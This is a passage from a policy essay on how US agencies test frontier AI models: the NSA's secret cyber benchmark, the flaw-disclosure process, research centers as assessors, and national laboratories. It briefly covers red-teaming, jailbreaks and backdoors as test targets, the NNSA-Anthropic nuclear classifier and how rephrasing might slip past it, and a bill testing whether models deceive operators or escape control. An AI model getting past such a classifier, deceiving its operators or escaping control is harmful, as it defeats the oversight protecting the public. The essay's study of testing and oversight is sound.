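On 7 August Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, asked four agencies for the framework's text, its legal authority and the names of the participating companies. It requested the same information about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse that the order created for finding and fixing software flaws. The group did not ask the NSA. A request there would probably have failed, because a 1959 statute lets the NSA withhold information about its activities even when the information is unclassified.

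By 1 September no agency had produced any records, and the group sued. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) argues that the order classifies only the benchmarking. The group had requested neither the benchmark nor the threshold. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. This refusal is hard to explain as a way to protect the test, because neither the rules for taking part nor a list of participants would help anyone build a cyberweapon.

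In December VandeHei reported that the NSA scrutinises unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them. VandeHei added that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models". The story gives no source for this, named or unnamed, and no model, company or reason. Some of the cases may already be public. The June directive to Anthropic would count as pulling a model back, and so might OpenAI's agreement later that month to limit its new models to partners the government had vetted.

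If officials have also rejected models that outsiders never heard of, the voluntary scheme is close to the licensing that clause (c) disclaims. Companies might comply without a legal order, since they saw in June how quickly the government could take a product off the market. The NSA later denied that it was slowing AI, but it was responding to reports about a pause in encryption research, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026), so the denial doesn't settle what happened to the models.

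### Why give the job to the NSA?

The NSA knows things about hacking that a civilian tester doesn't. CAISI can test a model on published flaws and training exercises, but the model may have read about the flaws, and the exercises may be easier than breaking into a real network with people defending it. NSA staff break into foreign networks, know of unpublished flaws, and have a good idea of what Chinese or Russian hackers can already do. Knowing what those hackers can do matters for setting a threshold, because a model that finds a certain kind of flaw in an hour is alarming if no hostile government can do the same, but much less so if several have done it for years.

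VandeHei calls the NSA the only federal agency with the skill and staff to red-team top models (attack them to find their weaknesses). That is unfair to CAISI, which also tests unreleased models. But the NSA has far more people, and the other agencies responsible for the benchmark are not equipped to lead. The Treasury is a finance department, and the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, says the cyber defence agency has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials under the Trump administration.

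Security is another advantage. Foreign spies would want to steal a model with its safeguards removed, and the NSA already has cleared staff and guarded buildings. CAISI would need years to acquire both. Still, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that gathering sensitive details about models in federal systems could make those systems a target.

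There is also a case for keeping the threshold itself secret. If it were public, a foreign developer would know what to aim for, and an American developer that wanted to avoid review could weaken its model just enough to score below it. Hickok (2026) criticizes the order in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* but accepts that secrecy stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect.

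This is a strong argument for hiding the test questions, but a weaker one for hiding any description of the level. The public knows that OpenAI's Astra model was the first to reach the top of the company's own cyber risk scale, and it is hard to see how knowing this helped attackers. The NSA could publish something similar, such as a sentence about the kind of network a covered model can break into unaided, and keep the tasks and scores secret.

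In May, Representative Jim Himes, a Democrat, said it would be "insane" not to give the NSA the most capable hacking tools (Defense One, 2026). He is probably right, but his argument supports letting the NSA have the models, not letting it decide which of them are too dangerous to release normally.

### Who doesn't get told

Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a think tank, complained in a post quoted by Breaking Defense that "you can't see or contest" the benchmark. He wrote that a company can decline to hand over its model but "can't decline the label." The label carries no legal duties under the order, but it could still scare off customers or draw attention from the export control office. A developer that doesn't know the standard can't plan for it or point out mistakes in it. Even if the NSA wants to explain a result, there may be nobody on the developer's safety team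 with a clearance.

How bad this is depends on the company. The NSA cannot use the order to compel access and says it wants every model, so it has good reason to keep the largest labs informed. A start-up with one promising model has much less to bargain with.

Hickok points out that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The law does require spy agencies to keep the congressional intelligence committees informed of their intelligence activities, but testing an American company's product may not count as an intelligence activity, and most members of Congress do not sit on those committees. Hickok also writes, very likely correctly, that nobody can use freedom-of-information requests to get the benchmarking criteria or the results.

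Without a published report, outsiders cannot tell whether the NSA treats rival companies alike. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, which has been in a legal fight with Anthropic. According to Defense One, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to lift some limits on military use of its models, and a judge temporarily blocked parts of the government's action. The NSA has exemptions that let it keep using Anthropic's models. There is no public evidence that the dispute has affected any assessment, but the public would have no way of finding out if it had.

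### The agency that uses the flaws

The NSA protects American networks and breaks into foreign ones, and those networks use the same software. Suppose its staff find an unknown flaw in a popular make of router. If they tell the manufacturer, it can fix the flaw for everyone, including the foreign ministry whose messages the NSA was using the flaw to read. If they keep quiet, the NSA can keep reading the messages, but a criminal may find the same flaw and use it to attack an American hospital.

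The government settles such cases through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, under a charter that the White House published in 2017. An agency that learns of a new flaw that isn't publicly known submits it to a secretariat run by the NSA. The secretariat tells the other agencies, and those with a stake say whether they want to disclose the flaw or keep it secret. If they cannot agree, a board votes. Its members include the Treasury, Commerce and Homeland Security as well as the intelligence agencies. They weigh how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much damage it could do and how useful it is for spying. The charter favours disclosure in most cases, and the board periodically reviews the flaws it has kept secret.

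Outsiders can't judge how well this works. The government has revealed that it disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year, but not how many it kept secret. The best-known failure came before the charter. For years the NSA kept secret a flaw in Microsoft Windows and a tool that exploited it, until someone stole the tool. Microsoft issued a fix in March 2017, and the thieves published the tool in April. In May, the WannaCry attack used it to lock computers around the world, including many in British hospitals.

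AI models strain this process. Mythos can find thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software, according to Breaking Defense, and a board that discusses flaws case by case cannot keep up. The charter also exempts flaws that an agreement with a private partner bars the government from disclosing. Under the executive order, developers hand over models subject to "nondisclosure requirements", which presumably protect the developers' secrets. The terms are unpublished, so it is unclear whether they also cover flaws that a model finds in other companies' software.

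The process also deals with flaws one at a time and doesn't cover models that find them. Defenders who get such a model early can close holes that the NSA may be using, so the agency has a reason to want the model held back and to use it in the meantime. Current and former officials told the New York Times, in an account repeated by Defense One, that the agency was already using Mythos to test the defences of US military networks, and testing how well the model finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. The executive order allows for conditions on the government's "use" of a model, so a developer could in principle insist that the NSA only test it. It is not public whether any developer has done so.

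None of this proves that the NSA's judgements are biased. The agency also suffers when American networks are insecure, and in December it urged people to move away from cryptography that the AI labs had found to be weak, although a code-breaking agency might have gained if people had kept using it. This is only moderate evidence in the NSA's favour, because at least two companies already knew of the weaknesses and it could not rely on keeping them secret.

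The rules for software flaws are better than the rules for models in that they give Commerce and the Treasury a vote on whether to keep a flaw secret. The NSA's director decides on a model after hearing advice. The NSA could write and grade the tests, and a board with votes from other departments could decide on each model. The government would keep nearly all the benefit of the agency's expertise, and officials who don't use exploits could outvote those who do.

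## What can a federally funded research center offer?

NSA staff know a lot about hacking, but they also use the flaws they find, so an outside opinion on their judgements would be useful. A federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) could provide one. Its staff are not government employees, but many hold clearances, and they may work on one agency's problems for decades. RAND, the policy research organisation, runs four of these centers, and MITRE, a nonprofit engineering company, runs six.

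There are 41 in all. They spent more than $31 billion of federal research money in the 2024 fiscal year, according to Gallo's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2026), written for the Congressional Research Service. About two-thirds of that went to the Department of Energy's national laboratories. Sixteen of the 17 laboratories are FFRDCs in law, and government employees run the other one. The laboratories have bomb designers and supercomputers, which makes them different enough to need separate treatment. Among the rest, these are the centers an agency would most likely turn to for work on AI models, with the federal research money each spent in 2024, from Gallo:

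| Center | Run by | Sponsor | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Security Engineering Center | MITRE | Defense Department | $1,432 million |
| Lincoln Laboratory | Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) | Defense Department | $1,361 million |
| Systems and Analyses Center | Institute for Defense Analyses | Defense Department | $235 million |
| Software Engineering Institute | Carnegie Mellon University | Defense Department | $147 million |
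| Center for Communications and Computing | Institute for Defense Analyses | Defense Department (NSA) | $85 million |
| National Defense Research Institute | RAND | Defense Department | $72 million |
| National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence | MITRE | NIST | $24 million |

### The legal form

The rules for FFRDCs are in the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's rulebook for buying goods and services. A rewrite of the regulation moved them from section 35.017 to sections 35.401 through 35.409. The Defense Department has used the new text since 1 February 2026, under its *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 35*. The government proposed the permanent rule on 18 September but gave no date for a final version, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*.

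Under the new text, *FAR Overhaul*, an agency may set up a center only for a special, long-term research need that neither government staff nor existing contractors can meet as effectively. The agency must normally give at least 90 days' public notice and must have people who can judge the center's work. It then signs a renewable sponsoring agreement of up to five years with the organisation that will run the center. The agreement sets out the center's purpose and whether the center may work for anyone else.

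A federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) gets special access to the government's data, staff and buildings, and to suppliers' confidential data. This access would be valuable for AI testing, but a developer might worry about how a tester would use its secrets. An ordinary contractor that had examined unreleased models from OpenAI and Google could use what it learned to win other business. An FFRDC is not allowed to use its privileged access to compete with private companies, or to bid against them for federal contracts other than contracts to run an FFRDC.

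The center must also be free of organizational conflicts of interest, act objectively and independently, and disclose its affairs fully to its sponsor. The Defense Department accepts only nonprofit operators, according to the primer *FFRDCs* by MITRE, which has an obvious interest in the subject. The department also may not fund a center with a trustee on the board of a profit-making defense contractor, unless it has approved the center's conflict-of-interest policy. Microsoft has defense contracts, so this rule would apply to a trustee who was also a Microsoft director.

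The ban on competing has two notable exceptions. It does not cover the center's parent organisation, so MIT can bid for contracts that Lincoln Laboratory can't. Three defense centers that work mainly as laboratories (Lincoln, the Software Engineering Institute and the Center for Communications and Computing) may also respond to government calls for research proposals.

Before renewing the agreement, the sponsor must review whether it still needs the center, whether someone else could do the work, and whether the center is efficient and has stayed objective. The head of the sponsoring agency makes the final decision.

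### Testing models and releasing the results

MITRE researchers published a set of tests, OCCULT, in early 2025. The tests measure how much a language model could help with offensive cyber operations, which is close to what the NSA's secret benchmark is supposed to measure. One part is a multiple-choice exam on hackers' methods. DeepSeek-R1 answered more than 90% of the questions correctly, so the exam was already little use for distinguishing the best models. Another part, in which models act as the attacker in a simulated network, is the better test because a model can answer questions about hacking without being able to break into anything. MITRE had therefore been working on the problem for more than a year when the executive order assigned it to the NSA.

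In 2024, some staff at the Software Engineering Institute wrote a paper with OpenAI employees on how to evaluate language models for cybersecurity. They recommended realistic tasks over tests of factual recall.

Both projects were public, but a center working for the Defense Department can't always choose what to publish. Suppose Lincoln Laboratory finds that a model can get past a certain network defense. Any classified details have to go into a classified report. The defense office in charge of the project decides who can see the rest by choosing one of six distribution statements, which range from release to anyone to release only as that office directs. Contracts for sensitive work usually forbid the laboratory to publish even unclassified results until the office agrees. The laboratory can write a public version and argue for its release, but it cannot overrule the office.

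Defense research contractors also have to send the full final report, "not a summary", to the Defense Technical Information Center, the department's archive. The archive accepts reports classified up to Secret through a separate channel. Archiving is a useful safeguard because a copy survives outside the office that ordered the work, and a cleared researcher may find it years later. It may do little for the NSA's benchmark, since much of the agency's work is classified above Secret.

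Anything a contractor publishes, except articles in scientific journals, must carry a notice that the opinions are the authors' own and not necessarily the department's. This notice may make officials slightly more willing to release a finding they dislike.

### The proposal for outside assessors

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026), Mingyan Liu proposed giving these centers a formal part in the NSA's work on AI. Liu objects that Executive Order 14409 lets the NSA's director both set the standard for covered frontier models and apply it. Nobody outside the agency has both the expertise and the standing to catch mistakes, which Liu thinks makes the scheme less credible.

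Liu wants the Defense Department to designate qualified FFRDCs as third-party assessors, and names four candidates: MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, Lincoln Laboratory, the Software Engineering Institute and the Center for Communications and Computing. All four have worked on AI and cybersecurity, know the agencies involved, and have secure buildings. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. The arrangement is modelled on FedRAMP, the government's programme for approving cloud services, in which an outside assessor examines a service and officials decide whether to authorize it. A companion proposal would have NIST publish criteria for choosing the order's "trusted partners".

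Liu gives two descriptions of the assessors' job: assessing the evaluation standards, and acting as an intermediary between the developers and the deciding agencies. To assess the standards, a center would read the NSA's questions and its threshold, perhaps once or twice a year, and check whether the models that pass the threshold are the dangerous ones. To assess each model, it would have to run or repeat the tests within the 30 days the order allows. Checking the standards is less work and probably more valuable, because a badly placed threshold affects every model.

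Liu concedes that an extra assessor takes time and money, but considers this manageable because the centers already have defense contracts and suitable staff. Liu is probably too optimistic. Congress limits the number of staff-years that the Defense Department may use at its FFRDCs each year. In a 2018 Government Accountability Office (GAO) report, defense officials said that demand was far above the limit and that some work had to wait until later years, which is longer than a developer with a finished model will wait.

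This limit may be avoidable, because it doesn't apply to work that the centers do for other agencies. If CAISI paid Lincoln Laboratory to check the benchmark, the work would not use any of the Defense Department's staff-years. The acquisition rules permit this if the sponsor agrees and private companies cannot do the work. However, CAISI has little money to spare, and the NSA would have to let the laboratory see the benchmark.

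### How independent would the assessors be?

According to Liu, the centers have no stake in whether a model is labelled a covered frontier model. Their sponsoring agreements restrict outside work, so they do not rely on money from AI developers. This is largely right, and it makes an FFRDC more trustworthy on this question than a commercial testing firm that hopes to sell services to the same developers.

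But the protection depends on the agreement. The acquisition rules let a sponsor decide whether its center may take work from others, including organisations outside the government. The restrictions also do not cover the parent organisation. MIT was a founding member of NextGenAI, a research consortium that OpenAI launched in 2025 with $50 million in grants and computing. A rival developer could reasonably ask how MIT keeps Lincoln separate from the consortium, though MIT's membership is weak evidence that Lincoln's engineers would go easy on OpenAI. A RAND report on AI risk may also not come from a federal center, since RAND does much of that work outside its centers, with philanthropic money.

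I worry more about the sponsor. All four of Liu's candidates depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, and the Center for Communications and Computing works for the NSA directly. Its mathematicians are experts on codes and would be excellent at checking the labs' December findings, but they would also be reviewing the judgement of the agency that pays them.

Liu counts the centers' existing relationships with the agencies as a qualification. These relationships are useful because a newcomer might need months to learn how the NSA works. But a center that helped write the benchmark should not assess it, and it is not public whether any of the four helped write it.

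Sponsors rarely drop a research center, which gives it some protection when its findings are unwelcome. RAND has run Project Air Force, its center for that service, since 1946 and is unlikely to lose it over one unwelcome report. The acquisition rules encourage long relationships between sponsors and centers, partly to protect objectivity. Checking an AI benchmark would also bring in only a tiny share of the income of a center like Lincoln, so losing that work would do it little financial harm. Still, the Defense Department divides a limited number of staff-years among its centers, so it can punish a center by giving it fewer of them without closing it.

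The centers' record on ordinary conflicts of interest is fairly good, as far as anyone has checked. In 2019 the GAO found that all five of the Defense Department's study and analysis centers had policies that met the rules. However, none of Liu's four candidates is a study and analysis center. The rules also do not treat dependence on the sponsor as a conflict, and although they require a center to disclose everything to its sponsor, they do not require any public disclosure.

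Liu is right to leave the final decision with officials, who have to answer for it. But if the assessor reports only to the agency it is assessing, the agency can ignore the report without anyone else knowing. Sending a copy to the congressional intelligence committees would fix much of this problem. The NSA could still overrule the assessor, but it might have to explain why.

### The oversight record

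Sponsors do not always know how well their centers perform. In 2022 the GAO found that the Pentagon office in charge of the department's FFRDC program lacked yearly access to information on the centers' performance and effectiveness. In 2024 the GAO found that Homeland Security's review process might miss some of its centers' projects, which could lead to duplicated work. It also found that the department had not addressed the risks of relying on incomplete survey responses from users of the centers' work. These are bigger problems for secret AI testing than for most research, because outside scientists cannot read the reports and point out what the sponsor missed.

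More supervision would not necessarily help, because a sponsor can generate a lot of paperwork without learning whether the research is good. Gallo also reports complaints that the Department of Energy micromanages its laboratories, with hundreds of officials checking decisions that researchers and managers used to make.

Another complaint is "mission creep", Gallo's term for centers moving into new fields and taking on new customers. The FFRDC share of federally funded research and development rose from 5% in 1953 to 17% in 2024. Congress has tried to contain the defense centers with the limit on staff-years and, every year since 1993, a ban on new ones. Testing frontier AI models would be new work for most of the existing centers. The acquisition rules require each task to fit the center's purpose, mission, general scope or special competency, which gives a willing sponsor wide discretion.

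The long relationships that may protect a center's objectivity also shield it from rivals. Federal law lets agencies award FFRDC contracts without competition. In 2008 the GAO found that most agencies nonetheless required open competition. It found that the Defense Department still did not, but had begun to review its centers more thoroughly before renewing their contracts. A year later NASA's inspector general found that the agency had renewed its contract for the Jet Propulsion Laboratory without the required assessment of possible competitors.

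A trade association for contractors, whose members stand to gain business, argues that private firms can now do the systems engineering as well as the centers can. The Defense Business Board, a panel of business leaders that advises the Pentagon, agreed in 2016 that for-profit companies could provide most of the technical services. But it saw sound reasons to keep using FFRDCs where a contractor might have a conflict of interest or would need access to companies' confidential information, both of which apply to AI testing.

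More competition may not produce better work, either. Between 1998 and 2009 Congress required the Department of Energy to open its laboratory contracts to competition unless the secretary granted a waiver. The department estimated that each contest took about 18 months of staff time and cost every bidder $3 million to $5 million. It concluded that in most cases the new contractors did no better overall than the old ones. This is weak evidence because the department was judging its own contracts, but it suggests that critics expect too much from competition.

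### A new laboratory for the Commerce Department

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* makes the more ambitious proposal of creating an FFRDC for AI for the Commerce Department. Nearly two-fifths of the recommendations in the administration's AI Action Plan involve Commerce, but the department struggles to hire the people it needs to carry them out. New PhDs at AI companies often earn twice the pay cap for most government workers, and senior researchers earn at least five times the cap. An FFRDC is exempt from many federal limits on pay and hiring.

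The laboratory would develop ways to measure what AI models can do, help write international standards, and advise on which models and chips need export controls. It would also test models for security problems, including jailbreaks (prompts that bypass a model's safeguards), hidden backdoors, and attacks that extract information about biological weapons. Staff could do much of this without classified information, but some would need clearances, for instance to test whether a model could leak particular secrets.

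The proposal describes a prototype and a full laboratory. The prototype, with dozens of researchers and support staff, might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. The proposal compares the full laboratory to the Software Engineering Institute, which has about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million. Neither version would train models as large as the industry's, which can cost hundreds of millions of dollars each. Researchers would mostly experiment on existing models and perhaps build some small ones.

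To create the center, Commerce would have to show that nobody else can meet the need as well. The Federation of American Scientists argues that neither of two existing centers does the broad evaluation of frontier models that Commerce needs, because the Software Engineering Institute concentrates on defense and MITRE's center for NIST concentrates on cybersecurity. This is compatible with Liu's plan to use the Software Engineering Institute as an assessor, because the NSA's benchmark covers only hacking. The argument against using an existing center is weaker for the prototype, since Commerce could pay one for a few specific evaluations while deciding whether it needed its own laboratory.

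The time needed to set up a center is a serious drawback. Recent FFRDCs have taken about 18 months, and MITRE's center for NIST took 17 months from the first public notice in April 2013 to the contract in September 2014. If Commerce published a notice at the end of 2026, it might have a working laboratory in mid-2028. The annual ban on new defense centers would not obstruct a Commerce center, nor would a separate law that requires the Defense Department, Homeland Security and NASA to report to Congress and wait 60 days before spending defense money on a new center.

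Commerce might also find it hard to supervise the laboratory. The proposal gives this job to an expanded CAISI, which would need to grow substantially because even the prototype laboratory would have several times CAISI's current budget.

With Commerce as its sponsor, the laboratory would be more independent of the NSA than Liu's four candidates are, but it would not be independent of the administration. Officials who could stop CAISI's reports in June 2026 could similarly press Commerce to hold back the laboratory's findings or cut its funding at the next renewal. Commerce could guard against some of this by promising, in the sponsoring agreement, to let the laboratory publish anything neither hazardous nor legally protected. The laboratory might need such a promise anyway, because the proposal relies on the freedom to publish to attract good researchers who could earn far more at an AI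 company.

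## What can the national laboratories offer?

A new laboratory for the Commerce Department would not open until about 2028, and it would probably still have to borrow nuclear weapons experts. The Energy Department already has weapons designers among the scientific staff of its national laboratories. It has 17 of these laboratories, with more than 40,000 scientific staff, according to the *Department of Energy AI Act*, a 2024 Senate bill.

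### Who owns them and who runs them

The government owns the laboratory's site, decides what work it needs done and pays for that work. As at other FFRDCs, a contractor employs the staff, but the laboratory's contractor also runs the government's site, under a "management and operating" contract, a form that dates from the Manhattan Project. According to the National Academies' *Managing for High-Quality Science and Engineering at the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2013), the government uses this arrangement partly to draw on the management skills of companies and universities.

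The contractor is often a company that exists only to run one laboratory. Triad National Security, which according to the GAO won the Los Alamos contract in June 2018, belongs to the University of California, the Texas A&M University System and Battelle, a nonprofit research company. Most of the staff stay when a new contractor takes over, so a physicist who has worked at Los Alamos since 2000 has had three employers.

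The government reimburses the contractor's costs and pays a fee, part of which usually depends on how well the contractor met the department's goals that year. Between fiscal years 2006 and 2016, the government spent almost $193 billion on these contracts, and the GAO found only three cases in which a contractor got half or less of the available fee. Two of the three followed accidents at an underground waste store in New Mexico, where a truck caught fire and a drum packed at Los Alamos burst, according to the Exchange Monitor. Contractors do therefore lose fees over failures that everyone can see, but a careless evaluation of an AI model, kept in a classified file, would be much harder to notice.

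Some government employees dislike the fees altogether. In 2022, six employees of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency responsible for nuclear weapons, wrote that the contractors' parent companies brought the weapons sites no "lasting benefit" and that the companies' interests might conflict with national security. Defense Daily's *Ditch Award Fees For Prime Contractors* reports that they blamed the annual fee for this possible conflict.

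The NNSA oversees three of the laboratories. Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore design the nuclear explosives, and Sandia engineers most of the other parts of the weapon. The three laboratories also review one another's work. Ten others belong to the department's Office of Science and do mostly open research, although two of them, Oak Ridge and Pacific Northwest, also do classified work. The office also runs 28 shared facilities, such as particle accelerators. The House Science Committee notes that more than 40 Fortune 500 companies use the laboratories' equipment. The remaining four laboratories do applied work on energy and nuclear cleanup.

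### What the other venues lack

The laboratories' first advantage is legal. Nuclear weapon data is "born secret", meaning it is classified from the moment it is created, so a tester at CAISI without the right clearance can neither read it nor safely produce it. Weapons designers at the laboratories can compare a model's answer with the actual data.

They also have computers for this work. A test's questions, answers and scores may all be secret, so the model has to run on machines approved to handle them. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer that the three weapons laboratories share. That December, in *Transformational AI Capabilities for National Security* (2025), the NNSA asked companies what they could offer for training, adapting and running models in classified settings, which suggests it thought it needed more than it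 had. In June 2026 the NNSA (2026) announced a cloud service, built with Amazon, that connects its sites and can handle nuclear weapon data classified up to Secret. According to the White House, the president's 2027 budget request includes $1.2 billion to support seven AI supercomputers at Argonne and Oak Ridge, two of the science laboratories.

The laboratories also employ experts who can recognise dangerous information. A layman will see danger in a plausible but wrong recipe for a nerve agent, and may mistake a correct one for ordinary industrial chemistry. Chemists at Livermore's Forensic Science Center can tell the two apart because the center analyses samples for the international chemical weapons watchdog. Several laboratories also employ biologists who work on dangerous pathogens. Ten of the laboratories joined the TRAINS Taskforce when CAISI's predecessor set it up in 2024.

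The laboratories' advantage is much bigger for nuclear weapons than for anything else. Universities and private firms know a great deal about viruses, and much of the research on what makes a virus dangerous is published. The NSA knows more than the laboratories do about breaking into foreign networks. But a company that wants to test how much its model has learned about warheads has almost no alternative to the laboratories.

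### Testing Claude on nuclear weapons

The NNSA began testing Claude, Anthropic's family of models, in April 2024. Its staff tried to get Claude 3 Sonnet, and later Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to provide information that could help someone build a weapon. Anthropic believed this was the first time anyone had used a frontier model in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*. The company did not disclose the findings.

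Anthropic seems to have learned only a little more. In its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, the company wrote that, to protect nuclear information, the NNSA gives it high-level metrics and guidance. Anthropic therefore knew roughly how its model had done but not what the right answers were.

After a year of this, the two sides built something that could leave the secret room. It was a classifier, a second AI system that sorts conversations into harmless and worrying ones, much as a spam filter sorts email. Anthropic describes the process:

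1. The NNSA drew on its tests to write a list of signs that a conversation might be about building a nuclear weapon, rather than about nuclear power, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that allowed it to share the list with Anthropic's staff.
2. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier.
3. Starting from examples the NNSA supplied, Anthropic generated hundreds of artificial prompts, some harmful and some benign, and ran the classifier on them.
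4. The NNSA checked whether the classifier's labels were right. Anthropic made changes, and they repeated the cycle.

The artificial prompts let Anthropic and the NNSA avoid showing each other customer conversations and government secrets, respectively.

I think it worked mainly because the classifier requires much less secret knowledge than the original test. The test involved grading Claude's answers, which can give some of that knowledge away, while the classifier only judges whether a user seems to be trying to build a bomb. An expert can flag a kind of question as worrying without revealing the answer. Some information still leaks, because a company that sees an innocent-looking question on the list learns that the question matters. The NNSA presumably chose the signs on the list with this in mind.

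The price is that the classifier tells nobody whether Claude could actually help. That result stayed with the government.

### How good is the classifier?

In the published test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, wrongly flagged none of the benign ones, and labelled 96.2% of all the prompts correctly. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that it passed the other 5.2% of the harmful conversations as benign. Someone who can rephrase a question 20 times would probably get one through, though a real attempt to build a weapon would take many questions, and the classifier could catch any of them.

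The "no false alarms" result is weaker than it looks. All the errors came from harmful prompts, so the overall error rate of 3.8% must equal 5.2% multiplied by the harmful share of the test:

harmful share = 0.038 ÷ 0.052 ≈ 0.73

Only about a quarter of the prompts were benign. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports more than 300 prompts in all. If the total was close to 300, about 80 were benign. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of benign conversations would have about a 45% chance of making no mistakes on 80 of them (0.99^80).

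A false-positive rate of 1% could make most of the classifier's alarms false. If people had 100,000 conversations with Claude on nuclear subjects and 100 were harmful, the classifier would catch about 95 of those but also flag about 1,000 harmless ones, so more than nine in ten alarms would be false. It may do better than this, but the test is too small to show it. Anthropic also improved the classifier over several rounds of feedback, and if the final figures come from prompts already used in that process, they overstate its accuracy.

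Anthropic then ran the classifier on a percentage of real traffic, where it did raise false alarms. It flagged some conversations about nuclear weapons that were prompted by news from the Middle East. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, classified them as harmless. The classifier also caught some of Anthropic's own testers, who were sending Claude alarming prompts and did not know it was running. This is encouraging, but professional testers may write more obvious prompts than a careful weapons builder would. Anthropic has given no miss rate for real traffic, and one would be hard to calculate because nobody knows how many harmful conversations every system missed.

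Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, calls the effort security theater. She argues that if Claude never saw nuclear secrets in training, the classifier has nothing to guard. Her challenge to the publicity is fair, but she underrates what a model can do with open material. The 1979 hydrogen bomb article didn't draw on classified documents either. The NNSA tested whether Claude can do something similar, so the evidence that would settle the argument exists, but neither Khlaaf nor her readers can see it.

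Anthropic said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could build similar classifiers with the NNSA.

### Biological and cyber tests

The public record on the national laboratories is much thinner. In July 2024 OpenAI and Los Alamos announced a study of whether GPT-4o helps people with laboratory tasks such as growing cells or putting foreign genes into bacteria. The design was sensible, because a model can answer textbook questions correctly and still be useless to someone doing the experiment. OpenAI was still describing the partnership as part of its biological safety work in June 2025, but that does not show that the study produced results.

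In January 2026, Anthropic described a cybersecurity experiment with Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. To help defenders rehearse, researchers had Claude help stage attacks on a simulated water treatment plant. They estimated that Claude could rebuild an attack in hours, where people would have needed weeks. An attacker could also learn from this result that Claude saves time, but the laboratory and the company evidently thought the general finding was safe to publish.

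Other departments want the same expertise. Wilkinson (2026), in *DHS finds a technology partner in the Energy Department*, reports that in September 2026 Homeland Security joined the Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's programme for using AI in science, and went to the laboratories for help with other projects. This is evidence of demand for the laboratories' expertise, but not of any particular tests on AI models.

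### Proposals to put testing in the Energy Department

The Department of Energy AI Act of 2024 never passed. It would have given the department $2.4 billion a year for five years to build and use AI and required it to evaluate AI risks, according to a legislation database's summary of the bill.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a much tougher bill in September 2025. Their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would require testing of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The Secretary of Energy could require developers to hand over materials including the code, training data and weights. A developer that refused could not release the model and would pay at least $1 million per day of violation.

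The department would have 90 days to set up "standardized and classified testing". Its testers would have to attack models at least as hard as real criminals are likely to. They would check whether a model helps with weapons and look for signs that it deceives its operators or escapes their control. These tests would be far broader than the NSA's benchmark. Each developer would get a formal report. Within 360 days, Congress would get a plan for permanent regulation, with options as drastic as nationalization, and it would get an update every year. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

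Under the bill, developers may release a model as long as they take part and supply the materials, even if the model gets a very poor report. The government might find some other way to stop the release, but the bill doesn't provide one. The bill also doesn't require the department to publish any results. It calls for independent outside assessments "to the extent feasible", but those would be classified too.

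The bill asks the department to study some kinds of incidents the laboratories know little about, such as the erosion of healthy labor markets. The text doesn't mention the national laboratories, though the secretary would almost certainly use them. The bill was still a proposal in early 2026 and has not become law since.

A less drastic idea is to move CAISI out of the Commerce Department. Transformer reported that some members of the House Science Committee discussed moving it to the Energy, War or State Department in mid-2026. They worried that Commerce's main job, promoting economic growth, could conflict with safety. The Energy Department has national security resources and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. A bill before the committee proposed a study of moving CAISI out of NIST, but only to another part of Commerce. Transformer judged that no move was imminent.

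I don't find the argument about Commerce's mission a very convincing reason to choose Energy. The Energy Department is running the Genesis Mission with the same companies that CAISI tests, so it also has reasons to want them to succeed. Better access to nuclear experts is a stronger reason, but CAISI already gets some of that access through the TRAINS Taskforce.

The center seems to be moving closer to the White House instead. In October the administration was planning to transfer three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites The Information. A White House official attributed the plan to problems coordinating with Commerce.

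*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) gives the laboratories a smaller role that may suit them better. They would join NIST and the defense, intelligence and health agencies in writing a scale of AI hazards, modelled on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities. Each level would have required safeguards, and the agencies would publish the scale within six months. Developers would know the standard they had to meet, which they do not under the NSA's classified threshold. The laboratories could still keep the weapons knowledge behind the scale secret.

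### Clearances and pay

Staff who handle nuclear weapon data generally need a Q clearance, the Energy Department's highest. The background investigation often takes months and can take more than a year, during which a developer may release several models. The department normally gives these clearances only to US citizens, which rules out a large share of the people who know how to test a frontier model. A laboratory can instead teach cleared physicists to test models, as the NNSA apparently did with Claude, but the physicists may miss tricks that an experienced AI researcher would try.

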